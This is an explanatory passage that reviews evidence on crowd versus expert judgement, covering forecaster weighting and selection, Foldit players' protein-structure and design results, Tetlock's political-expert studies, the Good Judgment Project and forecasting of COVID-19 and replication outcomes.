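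Budescu and Chen tested contribution weighting on 104 events and 420 volunteers who had each forecast at least ten of them. On a scale where 100 is perfect and always guessing 50% earns 75, the plain mean scored 83.7 and the contribution-weighted mean 88.3. Weighting people by their own past scores did worse than the plain mean, at 77.4, possibly because the volunteers chose their own questions, so a high score could reflect easy ones. On 90 later events, the contribution-weighted mean beat the plain mean 71 times, but it did worse on average on the 16 about the economy.

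### When selection backfires

A short record can be mostly luck. If 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 11 of them will get nine or more right. On the next ten questions, those 11 should average five right each.

Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, used professional economists' forecasts from a European Central Bank survey to estimate how long a record must be before weighting people's forecasts is reliably better than taking a plain mean. Weights designed to be optimal, which take account of each person's accuracy and how far people's errors are correlated, needed about 32 past judgements per person for inflation and about 48 for unemployment. Contribution weights needed somewhat fewer. A forecaster can build up that record in a season of short-range questions, but not on questions that take ten years to resolve.

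Skill may also fail to carry over to a new subject. In a separate test with the same bank's survey, Budescu and Chen found that the six top contributors gave the best inflation forecasts, though they chose that number with hindsight. For economic growth, the experts as a group did worse than someone who assigned equal probability to every range of outcomes, so there was little skill to select. Only 27% of the forecasters improved the crowd's forecasts on both subjects, and 41% did so on only one. Some forecasters' contributions also declined over the years, so an old record can be a poor guide even on the same subject.

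If forecasters have no track record, an organiser could judge them by their reasoning. Karvetski and colleagues had a language model check forecasters' written explanations for 60 features, such as the use of statistics or oversimplification. A forecaster's combined score correlated at about 0.55 with accuracy, though past accuracy had a stronger correlation. The score was better at identifying poor forecasters than the best ones. Human raters did worse, partly because they favoured long explanations, and length was almost unrelated to accuracy.

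### Generalists or specialists?

Those who agree on selecting judges still disagree about whether to choose generalists, such as superforecasters, or domain experts.

The argument for generalists is that forecasting is a skill of its own. Asked whether a government will fall this year, a good generalist first looks up how often similar governments fall, then adjusts for what is unusual about this one. A specialist may know so much about the present crisis that they give too little weight to that base rate. Karvetski and colleagues cite earlier research that found comparison with similar cases to be among the features of reasoning most closely related to accuracy. They also cite evidence that accurate forecasters revise their forecasts often and by small amounts. Both habits apply to any subject. In Budescu and Chen's first test, people who improved the crowd's forecasts on politics tended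 to improve them on military and policy questions too.

For AI, generalists can point out that societies usually absorb new technologies gradually, with regulation along the way. They can also point out that people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, so a panel of these researchers may share a bias that averaging their forecasts can't remove.

Specialists reply that the value of a base rate depends on the comparison used to produce it. Someone who compares AI with the internet will expect much less disruption than someone who compares it with the Industrial Revolution, and a record of forecasting elections doesn't show which comparison is right. Specialists can instead reason from causes, such as scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research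 Institute, describes both positions in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He says superforecasters have shown that they are accurate in ordinary times, but if AI is changing very fast, perhaps only people at the frontier understand it well enough.

In a tournament that Karger's institute ran in 2022, AI experts gave a 25% chance that annual world economic growth would exceed 15% before 2100. Superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger notes that the two groups agreed much more about what AI systems would be able to do. If so, much of their disagreement was about how quickly economies would put those abilities to use. An economist who studies how firms adopt technology might have more relevant expertise on that question than an AI researcher.

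Neither the superforecasters nor the experts were a random sample. Three superforecasters told Karger they didn't want to take part because they thought the risks weren't real, while some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. Karger warns against assuming the truth lies between the two groups' estimates, and recommends checking whether a decision would change with the other group's figure.

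### What selection can leave out

Supporters of large crowds reply that averaging everyone's forecasts avoids relying on the wrong few people, since organisers may not know in advance who the good judges are. For an unprecedented event, organisers have no track record to use in choosing judges and may rely on impressions instead. Mannes and colleagues note that people often mistake confidence or talkativeness for expertise.

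A large crowd is also more likely to include someone with a rare piece of information, as Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge. If one person in 200 has it, a random group of five will include someone who has it only 2.5% of the time, but a crowd of 1,000 will more than 99% of the time. A plain mean would still give that person's answer only a thousandth of the weight. The argument therefore supports crowd search, or methods such as the "surprisingly popular" answer, more than it supports averaging.

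Selecting forecasters by their record is especially likely to remove people who warn of rare events. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 10% each year, and one forecaster says so while everyone else says 1%. There is a 35% chance that ten years will pass without the disaster. The forecaster who was right will then have the worst record, and contribution weights won't help, because each 10% forecast will have made the crowd's score slightly worse.

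## What players of the protein-folding game Foldit achieved

Foldit, an online game in which members of the public work on the shapes of proteins, is the best-known example of crowd search. It grew out of Rosetta@home, a project in which volunteers let David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington, run calculations on their home computers. A screensaver showed them the protein folding as their computer worked. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker* (2020), Baker recalls that volunteers began writing in to say the computer was doing a bad job and they could do better.

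Most of the Foldit studies compared players with software. The 2016 contest did include trained crystallographers, but only two. Even so, press reports have often presented Foldit's results as gamers beating scientists.

### Turning folding into a game

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds. The chain folds into a compact shape, normally the one with the lowest energy, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. A computer can't feasibly find the shape by calculating the energy of every possibility, because even a small protein can bend and turn in about 1,000 separate ways, which gives too many combinations to check.

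Baker's laboratory therefore uses a program called Rosetta to search for the shape. Rosetta changes the protein a little, recalculates the energy and mostly keeps the changes that lower it. The search often gets stuck, as a walker who only goes downhill ends up in the nearest valley instead of the deepest one. To escape, the program would have to raise the protein's energy considerably before lowering it further.

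Foldit displays the protein on screen and converts the energy Rosetta calculates into a score, with lower energy earning more points. The display highlights faults such as overlapping atoms, empty spaces inside the protein, and water-repelling parts on the surface that belong in the core. Players can pull on the chain, rotate a section, freeze part of it in place or tie two parts together with a virtual rubber band. They can also run simplified versions of Rosetta's tools. "Shake" rearranges the side branches of the chain, "wiggle" adjusts the whole chain to lower its energy, and "rebuild" tries new shapes for a short stretch. The software does the calculations, and the player decides where to use each tool and when to accept a temporarily worse score.

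Introductory levels teach all this to people with no scientific training, and few of the top players work in biochemistry. Each puzzle stays open for a fixed time and has a public leaderboard. Players can compete alone or in groups, whose members pass half-finished structures to one another. Some specialise in opening moves and others in final refinements.

### Why most attempts can fail

Suppose n people each have a probability p of finding the answer, independently of one another. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This chance rises quickly as n grows, even when p is very small.

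| People | Chance of at least one success if p = 0.001 | Chance of at least one success if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

If 5,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of success, about five succeed and 4,995 fail. But if they think so alike that they amount to only 50 separate attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds drops from over 99% to about 5%. The organiser's test must also be very accurate. If it passes just 1% of bad answers, it would accept about 50 of them along with the five good ones, so only one in 11 accepted answers would be right.

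A computer can easily rank hundreds of thousands of structures by their Foldit score, so scientists then need to run slower, more reliable tests on only the best few.

### Players against Rosetta

In 2010 the game's developers published a test on ten proteins whose structures were not yet public. They compared the players' best-scoring model of each protein with the best-scoring model from one of Rosetta's automatic procedures, given the same starting models. The table gives each model's typical distance from the true structure in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre, each about the width of a hydrogen atom).

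| Puzzle | Players' error (Å) | Rosetta's error (Å) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 10.6 | 5.7 |

The developers counted the first five puzzles as wins for the players and the next three as roughly equal. Rosetta came closer to the true structure on the last two, but the developers dismissed its models as basically incorrect. By that standard, the players' win on puzzle 3 means little, because their model was as far from the true structure as Rosetta's was on puzzle 10, but their first two wins were large.

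In puzzle 1, two neighbouring strands of the protein were in each other's places. Swapping them back meant unravelling much of the structure, which made the score much worse before it got better. Rosetta tried some partly swapped shapes but dropped them because their energy was too high. Only 8% of players made the swap. If everyone has an 8% chance, a group of 50 has a 98% chance of including somebody who succeeds. The score was a good but imperfect guide to the right answer here. The players' closest model was 1.06 Å from the true structure, while their highest-scoring model was 1.36 Å away.

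No protein scientists competed in this test, so it shows only that people using Rosetta's tools could sometimes do better than Rosetta alone. Players did worse when a puzzle began with a fully stretched-out chain, because they had no partly correct shape to repair.

### The monkey virus protein

The best evidence for the popular claim comes from Khatib, DiMaio and colleagues (2011), in *Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease solved by protein folding game*. The protein was an enzyme from the Mason-Pfizer monkey virus, which causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. Scientists had grown crystals of it and measured how they scattered X-rays. Such measurements provide only part of the information needed to work out a structure. One common way to supply the rest is to start from a model that is already close, but for more than a decade nobody had a close enough model. *High-resolution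 structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer*, the crystallographers' paper, mentions "countless attempts".

Foldit's players had three weeks, and three members of a team called the Contenders built the winning model by working on it in turn. First, spvincent combined pieces of several rough models into a better one, then grabhorn improved its core, and mimi tucked in a misplaced loop. The model was then good enough for standard software to show within hours that it was almost certainly right, and the scientists finished the structure a few days later.

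In The Scientist's *Public Solves Protein Structure*, the Stanford biophysicist Rhiju Das called this way of working "more powerful than what a handful of experts could do". But a handful of people made the winning model. The crowd contributed by making it likely that such people would take part and find one another.

The scientists also did a good deal to make success possible. They chose this protein from a list of their own software's failures because it was small and folded as a single unit. They gave players ten rough models from an earlier experiment, all with poor scores, so that there was plenty of room for improvement. They had just added the tool that spvincent used to combine parts of different models. Finally, they picked the winner by checking the top-scoring models against the X-ray data, a test independent of the game's score.

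Players did much less well in CASP, a contest held every two years in which research groups predict protein structures that laboratories are about to publish. Khatib and his co-authors report that in the ninth contest, players did worse than the best methods on proteins that resembled known ones. In trying to lower the energy, players often distorted outer parts of the chain that had been right. For proteins with no known relatives, players started from models that Rosetta had already optimised. Almost any change lowered the score, so they made only tiny adjustments to shapes that were wrong overall.

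They had one notable success among those unfamiliar proteins. Rosetta had produced a very accurate model but ranked it fourth of five. A team called the Void Crushers picked it out and improved it into the best model any group submitted for that protein. Later, the scientists scrambled the doubtful parts of another starting model so that players would have to explore. The same team then produced the top-ranked model for the hardest puzzle in its category. The players' success therefore depended partly on how the scientists set up the puzzle.

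### An algorithm written by players

Foldit players can save a sequence of moves as a "recipe", a small program that others can run, copy and change. *Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players* (Khatib, Cooper and colleagues, 2011) covers three and a half months in which 568 players wrote 5,202 recipes. Players ran the most popular one, Blue Fuse, 24,273 times. A player called vertex wrote it by adapting another player's recipe.

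Blue Fuse repeatedly weakens and then restores the force that keeps atoms apart. When the force is weak, the protein can squeeze into shapes it couldn't otherwise reach. When the force returns, the protein expands and settles, often at a lower energy than before. Over the same period, scientists in Baker's laboratory independently developed an algorithm called Fast Relax that works in nearly the same way.

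The researchers compared Blue Fuse with Fast Relax on 6,758 models of 62 proteins. Blue Fuse found lower energies in less time than Classic Relax, the published method that Rosetta had used since 2002, but Fast Relax did better still. When the researchers rewrote Fast Relax using only the game's simplified tools, Blue Fuse did better in runs of less than 200 seconds. Players typically ran Blue Fuse for about 122 seconds.

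The headline of National Geographic's *Computer gamers develop problem-solving algorithm that beats scientists’ best efforts* was therefore wrong to say "best efforts", although the article itself describes Fast Relax as superior. The players beat a method that was several years old, with far less control over Rosetta than its developers had. Blue Fuse didn't replace the players either, because the researchers found no recipe that could produce a top model without a person deciding when and where to use it.

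### A contest with crystallographers

In *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework*, Horowitz, Koepnick and colleagues (2016) compared 469 Foldit players with 61 undergraduates, two trained crystallographers and two automatic programs on the same task. All received an electron-density map of a yeast protein and had to fit the protein's chain into it. Such a map is a three-dimensional cloud, computed from X-ray data, that shows roughly where the atoms are.

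In earlier trials, when the researchers only displayed the map on screen, players ignored it because their usual strategies earned more points. Once the game's score rewarded a good fit to the map, players matched several maps very accurately.

The players' best model beat the crystallographers' best, with a marginally better fit to the X-ray data and fewer overlapping atoms. But the organisers had first cut the players' models back to the parts of the protein that the better crystallographer had modelled. They did this because Foldit required players to model the whole chain, including parts too disordered to show up clearly in the map, which worsened their fit to the data. The crystallographers had left out most of these parts. The winning entry therefore depended on an expert's judgement about which parts the data could support.

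The contest was uneven in other ways. The two crystallographers worked separately, for about 8 and 14 hours, and had to use a standard modelling program. The winning players worked as a team over about 23 days, though one of them made most of the moves. The organisers analysed 1,094 of the players' models, and the best of that many has a large advantage over the best of two.

The Rosetta software deserves some of the credit too, because its energy calculation penalises overlapping atoms and other faults that the judges measured. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that professional crystallographers might also benefit from using it. But one of the two automatic programs used Rosetta and still produced a poorer model, so the players must have added something. The result is good evidence that a few skilled amateurs with the right software can match professionals at this task, but it doesn't show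 that they would beat professionals who had the same software and time.

### Designing new proteins

To design a protein, a player invents a shape and then looks for a chain of amino acids that will fold into it, which is the reverse of the usual problem. There are about 10^130 possible chains of 100 amino acids, according to Tatsumi-Koga and Koga (2026) in *Protein engineering*, and evolution has tried only a tiny fraction of them.

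Koepnick, Flatten and colleagues (2019), in *De novo protein design by citizen scientists*, set players this task in a series of seven-day puzzles. At first, the highest-scoring designs were long, stretched-out spirals with no core, which had very low computed energy but would not have held a single stable shape. To be stable, a design must have lower energy than every other shape its chain could take, but the score measured only the energy of the shape on screen.

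The developers added rules, including one that every protein must have a core. The next designs were compact, and six of the 12 that the laboratory tested folded properly. But they were all bundles of spirals, because these scored best. The developers therefore limited spirals to half of the chain. Players then produced more varied designs that looked just like an expert's, but only four of 37 worked. The players had bent the chain into strained positions that are rare in real proteins, and Rosetta's energy calculation barely penalised these positions. Professional users had never noticed the fault, because they usually built their designs from fragments of natural proteins.

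After the developers corrected the calculation and added better tools, 46 of the next 97 designs worked. The correction became a standard part of Rosetta, so the players had improved the scientists' software by finding ways to exploit it. Searching for exploits also helps people find faults in AI systems.

| Stage | Designs tested | Designs that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral bundles, after the first new rules | 12 | 6 (50%) |
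| Varied shapes, with the faulty energy calculation | 37 | 4 (11%) |
| Varied shapes, after the correction | 97 | 46 (47%) |

The useful work was more widely shared here than in the earlier studies. The 56 successful designs came from 36 players, and the most productive player contributed to ten of them. The 56 designs covered 20 different types of fold, including one not known in nature. The laboratory determined the exact structures of four designs, which closely matched the players' models.

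The laboratory tested only some of the players' designs. Scientists took the top-scoring designs and some others that looked plausible, used Rosetta to predict how each chain would fold, and rejected any that seemed likely to take a shape other than the intended one. The success rates cover only the designs that passed this filter. No experts designed proteins under the same conditions. Koepnick and colleagues instead compared the players' success rate with those in earlier publications, and judged the players' designs "by no measure inferior" to those of experts.

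In 2012 players also improved an enzyme that scientists had designed, rearranging part of it to make it work 18 times better, according to Massive Science. The experts had already done much of the work, and players tend to do best when they start from a partly successful structure, as they did here.

Eterna is a similar game about RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Its players choose a sequence of RNA's four building blocks that should fold into a given shape. The puzzle is easier to present than Foldit's because players mainly work out which blocks pair up, which a flat diagram can show. Eterna's organisers also make some of the designs in a laboratory and send the results to the players, so they can learn from real molecules as well as from a computed score. In the podcast episode *Thomas Karagianes*, Karagianes and Jonathan Romano discuss the project's work on COVID vaccines and cheap tuberculosis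 tests, and ways of combining players' intuition with AI.

### After AlphaFold

AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. It won the CASP contest in 2018, and a redesigned version won again in 2020 by a very large margin. A player called maithra asked on Foldit's forum, "Shall we stop folding proteins?"

Foldit had already stopped competing in CASP. According to replies on the forum, groups now had to submit predictions for every protein in a category, which was more than the players could handle, and many of the proteins were too large for the game. The developers had moved on to design and electron-density puzzles. But AlphaFold took over the job Foldit was best known for. Without any players, it can often supply the kind of starting model that scientists needed for the monkey virus enzyme. In CoSeC's *AlphaFold Revolution for Crystallographic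 Software* (2022), the crystallography software specialist Eugene Krissinel expected AlphaFold to have a "significant, if not devastating" effect on programs for determining structures.

AlphaFold gave Foldit a better test for protein designs. In 2021 the developers let players submit their designs to it and see whether it predicted the intended shape. *The AlphaFold prediction tool in Foldit*, by the staff member bkoep, reports that it would have been a useful filter for the designs in the 2019 study. Rejecting every design in which AlphaFold had less than 80% confidence would have spared the laboratory at least 65 tests and kept 50 of the 56 successes, raising the success rate from 38% to over 60%. This calculation used results that were already known, so the same cut-off might do less well on new designs.

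AI has since also been doing the inventive part of the work. In 2023 Baker's laboratory published RFdiffusion, a program that generates new protein shapes by itself. Foldit had fairly few players by then, and bkoep notes that most of the science puzzles in 2021 had fewer than 100 active players at a time.

Players now also repair structures that scientists have already published. In *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (Petrides, Joosten and colleagues, 2025), players reworked 58 poor-quality structures and submitted an average of about 80,000 solutions per puzzle. The researchers then ran an automatic repair program on each original structure and on the players' best version of it. Starting from the players' version gave better overall quality in 43 of the 58 cases.

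That measure mostly rewards realistic geometry and few overlapping atoms, which also earn points in the game. Fit to the X-ray data, a separate check, did not clearly improve. It got worse in 29 cases, but only eight changes in either direction were statistically significant, four of them improvements and four declines. One player produced the best solution to ten of the puzzles. In some others, the best solution came entirely from scripts and automatic tools, so better software could probably do part of this work too.

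Foldit's other current work is on small molecules that might become drugs. *Drugit* (2025) describes a project in which players suggested several thousand molecules that might attach to a particular human protein. Computer checks and a panel of experts narrowed these down to a few for the laboratory to make. Experiments confirmed that one attached to the protein as its designer had intended. Players were still working on such puzzles in April 2026, when Foldit asked them in *2748* (2026) for molecules to target SF-1, a protein that helps control hormones and is linked to endometriosis and several cancers.

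## Do crowds predict world events better than experts?

Software can score a Foldit player's structure within seconds, but nobody can check a forecast of an election or a war until the date has passed, so an organiser has to decide in advance whom to trust and how to combine their forecasts. People usually cite two projects led by Philip Tetlock as evidence that amateurs forecast such events better than experts. However, the first included very few amateurs, and the second never gave its best amateurs and the experts the same test.

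### Tetlock's study of political experts

Between 1984 and 2004, Tetlock collected predictions from people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. He gathered 82,361 predictions from 284 experts, according to a review of *Superforecasting*, his later book with the journalist Dan Gardner.

*Expert Political judgment*, Collins's summary of Tetlock's 2005 book of that name, describes a typical question as having three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed. Tetlock scored both calibration and discrimination, which is how sharply a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. A forecaster who gives every outcome one chance in three is guaranteed perfect calibration but shows no discrimination.

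The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field, yet they barely beat that strategy. About 15% of the events they gave little or no chance of occurring did occur, and about 27% of those they considered certain did not. They were no more accurate in their own field than outside it.

Tetlock and Gardner write in *Superforecasting* that the experts Tetlock studied did little better than guessing on many questions, but not on all. The experts beat chance most easily when forecasting one year ahead, and their accuracy fell close to chance at three to five years. These findings became less well known than Tetlock's joke that the average expert was about as accurate as a chimpanzee throwing darts. The Journal of Accountancy, for example, said the experts' forecasts were no more accurate than a monkey's darts.

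Some readers also wrongly concluded that ordinary people did as well as the experts, partly because Tetlock used the word "dilettante" for experts who were forecasting outside their own area. When technicalities and colleagues checked the book, they found that these people had PhDs too. The only laypeople were psychology undergraduates at Berkeley. The economist Bryan Caplan points out in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that the students did far worse than the experts, and worse than random guessing.

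Caplan also thinks the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps guessing at random. Tetlock left out questions with obvious answers and divided the possible outcomes into sensible ranges. If the options for next year's growth had been a fall of more than 20%, a rise of more than 20% and anything in between, every economist would have easily beaten random guessing. How far experts beat chance depends on who writes the questions, as Tetlock himself warned in Wharton Magazine's *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*.

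The comparison with statistical rules is more damaging to the experts, because the rules were applied to the same questions. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that a simple rule that projected the recent past forward beat the experts, and that more sophisticated models beat them by much more. One reason, according to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, is that forecasters expected too much change, and specialists did so more than dilettantes.

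The best experts were those Tetlock called foxes, who drew on many ideas and distrusted grand theories, and the worst were hedgehogs, who explained most things with one big idea. After a wrong forecast, foxes changed their minds by 59% of the amount that Bayes's theorem required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. Even the foxes did much worse than the better statistical models.

All these results describe the average individual. They don't show how well the same experts would have done if their forecasts had been pooled, and the study had no large pool of amateurs to compare with them.

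### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock had previously measured forecasters' accuracy, and in IARPA's tournament he tried to improve it. He and Barbara Mellers advertised for volunteers through professional societies and popular blogs, and several thousand people joined at the start. Their team's forecasts were 35% to 72% more accurate than those of the other four teams, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that IARPA stopped funding the other teams after the second year.

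The project randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions so it could measure what each one added. Some received training in avoiding common biases and using base rates. Some worked alone, some worked in teams, and others traded in a prediction market. The table gives the gains as percentage reductions in the Brier score, so a fall from 0.30 to 0.27 counts as 10%.

| Comparison | Reduction in Brier score |
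|---|---|
| Trained forecasters against untrained ones | 6% to 11% |
| Teams against individuals | 23% |
| Ordinary teams against a pooled crowd | about 10% |
| Prediction markets against ordinary teams | about 20% |
| Teams of superforecasters against prediction markets | 15% to 30% |

The training figure comes from *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), which covers all four years of the tournament. It is a good result for a course that took less than an hour. The other figures are Tetlock's, collected by AI Impacts. Combining the last three gives teams of superforecasters a score roughly 39% to 50% lower than the plain crowd's. This estimate is rough because the comparisons may not all cover the same questions.

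Who made the forecasts seems to have affected accuracy more than whether they used a prediction market or a poll. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports that the advantage of elite crowds over less select ones was substantially larger than any difference between markets and polls. In Edge's 2015 master class on superforecasting, Tetlock said that superforecasters looking 400 days ahead were about as accurate as regular forecasters looking 80 days ahead.

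Some of what made people good forecasters could be seen in advance. AI Impacts describes a statistical model that combined people's intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness with their training, teamwork and time spent deliberating and updating their forecasts. The model's correlation with accuracy was 0.64, so it accounted for about 41% of the variation in accuracy between people.

The project then used an algorithm to pool the individual forecasts. The most accurate version, called All Surveys Logit, took recent forecasts from a selection of volunteers and gave more weight to those with good records, relevant expertise and promising psychological test results. It then extremised the result, moving it closer to 0% or 100%. Nobody can cleanly separate the algorithm's contribution from that of selecting good forecasters, because its weights also favoured them. Together, these methods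 helped the project beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

### Did amateurs beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

In November 2013, the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius, citing an unnamed participant, wrote that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepted messages and other secrets. Writers now usually support the claim with a later, unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA. But fewer than 20% of the questions in Goldstein's study had closed when the column appeared, so Ignatius's figure probably came from somewhere else.

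Goldstein compared the project's volunteers with a prediction market on the US intelligence agencies' classified network, where analysts traded in points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market received about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people over its ten-year life. On 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, the market had an average Brier score of 0.23, while All Surveys Logit scored 0.15, which is 34.7% lower.

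The analysts' forecasts came from a thinly traded market, while the volunteers' came from a carefully tuned algorithm. Goldstein's study also included a prediction market run by the Good Judgment Project, which allows a fairer comparison between markets. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) notes that the volunteers' advantage in that comparison was only about 10% and not statistically significant.

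A 10% advantage would put the volunteers' market at about 0.21, so most of the famous gap is between that market and the project's algorithm. technicalities and colleagues think the algorithm would have improved the analysts' forecasts too, perhaps dramatically. But the algorithm drew on superforecasters as well as ordinary volunteers, whereas the project had no market for superforecasters until the following year.

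When that market opened, it was about as accurate as All Surveys Logit on the same questions, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report no statistically significant difference. They sell superforecasters' work, and the analysts did not take part in the comparison, but the result suggests that a market can do well if its traders are good enough. Another experiment asked traders to state a probability before each trade. Pooling these probabilities by algorithm was at least as accurate as the market price, and combining the pooled forecast with the price was more accurate than the price alone. So a market price can leave out some of what its traders know.

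Goldstein's comparison had other weaknesses. He singled out All Surveys Logit after seeing how about 20 methods had performed, although several others came within 2% of it. Volunteers on the survey platform earned rewards according to the measure he used, while traders in both markets did not. That measure averaged each question's score over the days it stayed open, so an early forecast counted for more if the event happened soon and closed the question. This rewarded people for stating probabilities slightly too high.

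It is also unclear whether the analysts stuck to their areas of expertise or treated the market as a break from them. Christian Ruhl, in a reply to technicalities and colleagues, suggests that a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble. He adds that people tend to overrate information because it is secret, so classified material may sometimes have made the analysts less accurate.

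Volunteers without secret information did about as well as analysts who had it when both groups traded in prediction markets. The volunteers' forecasts were clearly more accurate when they included superforecasters and were pooled with a better method. Nobody has published a test that selects analysts and pools their forecasts in the same way, so the evidence does not show that crowds beat experts in general.

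Researchers have also compared the analysts' market with the agencies' written reports, which rarely state probabilities. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and had five experienced analysts read the reports and estimate the probability each forecast implied. The market's probabilities differed from the outcomes by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.42 for the probabilities inferred from the reports. Giving the five readers up-to-date news reduced the reports' average error only to 0.39.

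Mandel (2019), in the commentary *Too soon to tell*, objected that the result depended on the readers. Better forecasters drew more accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers, so the study may have measured the readers' skill more than the reports' accuracy. Even if the result holds, both sides were professional analysts, so it favours pooling experts' judgements over reading their prose and provides no evidence about amateurs.

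The agencies made little use of either method. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market, and its funding ended in 2020. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why, and 60% gave answers that pointed to bureaucratic politics and 56% to decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities. That lack of interest is partly reasonable, because a minister can't learn from a 70% probability alone what is causing a crisis or how to prevent it. Ezra Karger notes in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris that the Good Judgment Project did not study the quality of forecasters' explanations.

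### Forecasting COVID-19

In April 2020, researchers asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public to predict four figures for the end of that year, such as the number of deaths from COVID-19 in the UK. For each figure, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. The experts were more accurate than even the members of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021, *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*). But the experts also badly underestimated the pandemic. Their ranges contained an average of 1.8 of the four answers, when well-calibrated ranges would have contained three.

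People who forecast as a hobby did much better than the general public. IFP reports that Metaculus users predicted US cases and deaths more accurately than a panel of experts whose forecasts were also pooled. The forecasting company Hypermind compared experts with experienced forecasters on 217 questions about infectious diseases. The experienced forecasters were about 3% more accurate than the experts, and people in both groups did best. These experts had chosen to take part, so they may have been better forecasters than most of their colleagues.

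The British public answered once, with no practice and little reason to look anything up, while Metaculus users choose their questions, follow the news and revise their forecasts. This difference probably mattered most, and calling both groups "laypeople" obscures it.

### Forecasting the results of research

Experimental results make good forecasting questions, because the answer exists but the forecaster can't look it up. For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope had nearly 10,000 online workers press two keys alternately for ten minutes. Different groups had different incentives, such as a small payment per 100 presses or a donation to charity. The economists then showed forecasters the results for three groups and asked them to predict the average number of presses in 15 others.

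The mean forecast of 208 academics beat 96% of the individual academics. Academics with more citations, a more senior post or a more relevant field did no better than the rest, which is similar to what Tetlock found for political experts. The academics were better than non-experts, including students and online workers, at predicting how many times people would press the keys, but the non-experts were just as good at ranking the incentives from least to most effective. The ranking may be enough for someone who only wants to know which of several policies will work best.

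Researchers have also bet in prediction markets on whether published findings would hold up when another team repeated the study. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combines four such projects, covering 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. If a price above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right 73% of the time. Market prices were only slightly more closely correlated with the outcomes than the participants' average survey answers were (0.58 against 0.56).

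The traders were mostly researchers, so these were crowds of experts. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) asked 233 people without a psychology PhD to predict whether 27 studies would replicate, based on plain-language descriptions. The participants were right 59% of the time, or 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. The researchers' markets did better, but they pooled many people's judgements, while these figures are for individuals judging a different set of studies.

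A statistical model predicted which studies would replicate about as well as the researchers did. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) trained the model on features of the original studies, such as sample size and reported effect size. It classified about 70% of replications correctly when tested on studies outside its training data.

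### When the experts did better

| Comparison | More accurate side | Did it pool the experts? |
|---|---|---|
| Political experts and undergraduates | Experts | No |
| Analysts' market and volunteers' market | No clear difference | Yes |
| Analysts' market and volunteers' best algorithm | Volunteers, by about 35% | Yes, by another method |
| British experts and the public on COVID-19 | Experts | No |
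| Expert panel and Metaculus on US COVID-19 figures | Metaculus | Yes |
| Health experts and experienced forecasters on infectious diseases | Forecasters, by about 3% | Yes |
| Academics and non-experts on experimental results | Academics on size, neither on ranking | Only to compare with single academics |

In this table, experts clearly outperformed only people with little practice in forecasting. When a comparison pooled the forecasts on both sides, the crowd did at least as well as the experts, but its members were volunteers who forecast regularly, and some had been selected for their accuracy. None of these studies tested a pool of ordinary people against an equally well-made pool of experts. The table is therefore stronger evidence for the value of practice and selection than for the value of large numbers of forecasters.

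Experts also have an advantage when they know something the crowd can't find out. US intelligence officials called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine notable in early December 2021, and later very high. Metaculus users did not put it above 50% until mid-February 2022, days before the invasion. On 18 February they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv. IFP adds that most amateurs would not understand the question in highly technical subjects such as research mathematics.

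Simple statistical rules beat the experts in Tetlock's first study and roughly matched researchers' prediction markets on whether studies would replicate. IFP's review finds that the best human forecasters have since done better than statistical models. These models need plentiful data and a fairly stable trend, and many political questions have neither. A simple rule can still be a useful minimum standard, because a panel adds nothing to the forecast if it can't beat a rule that predicts things will continue as they are.

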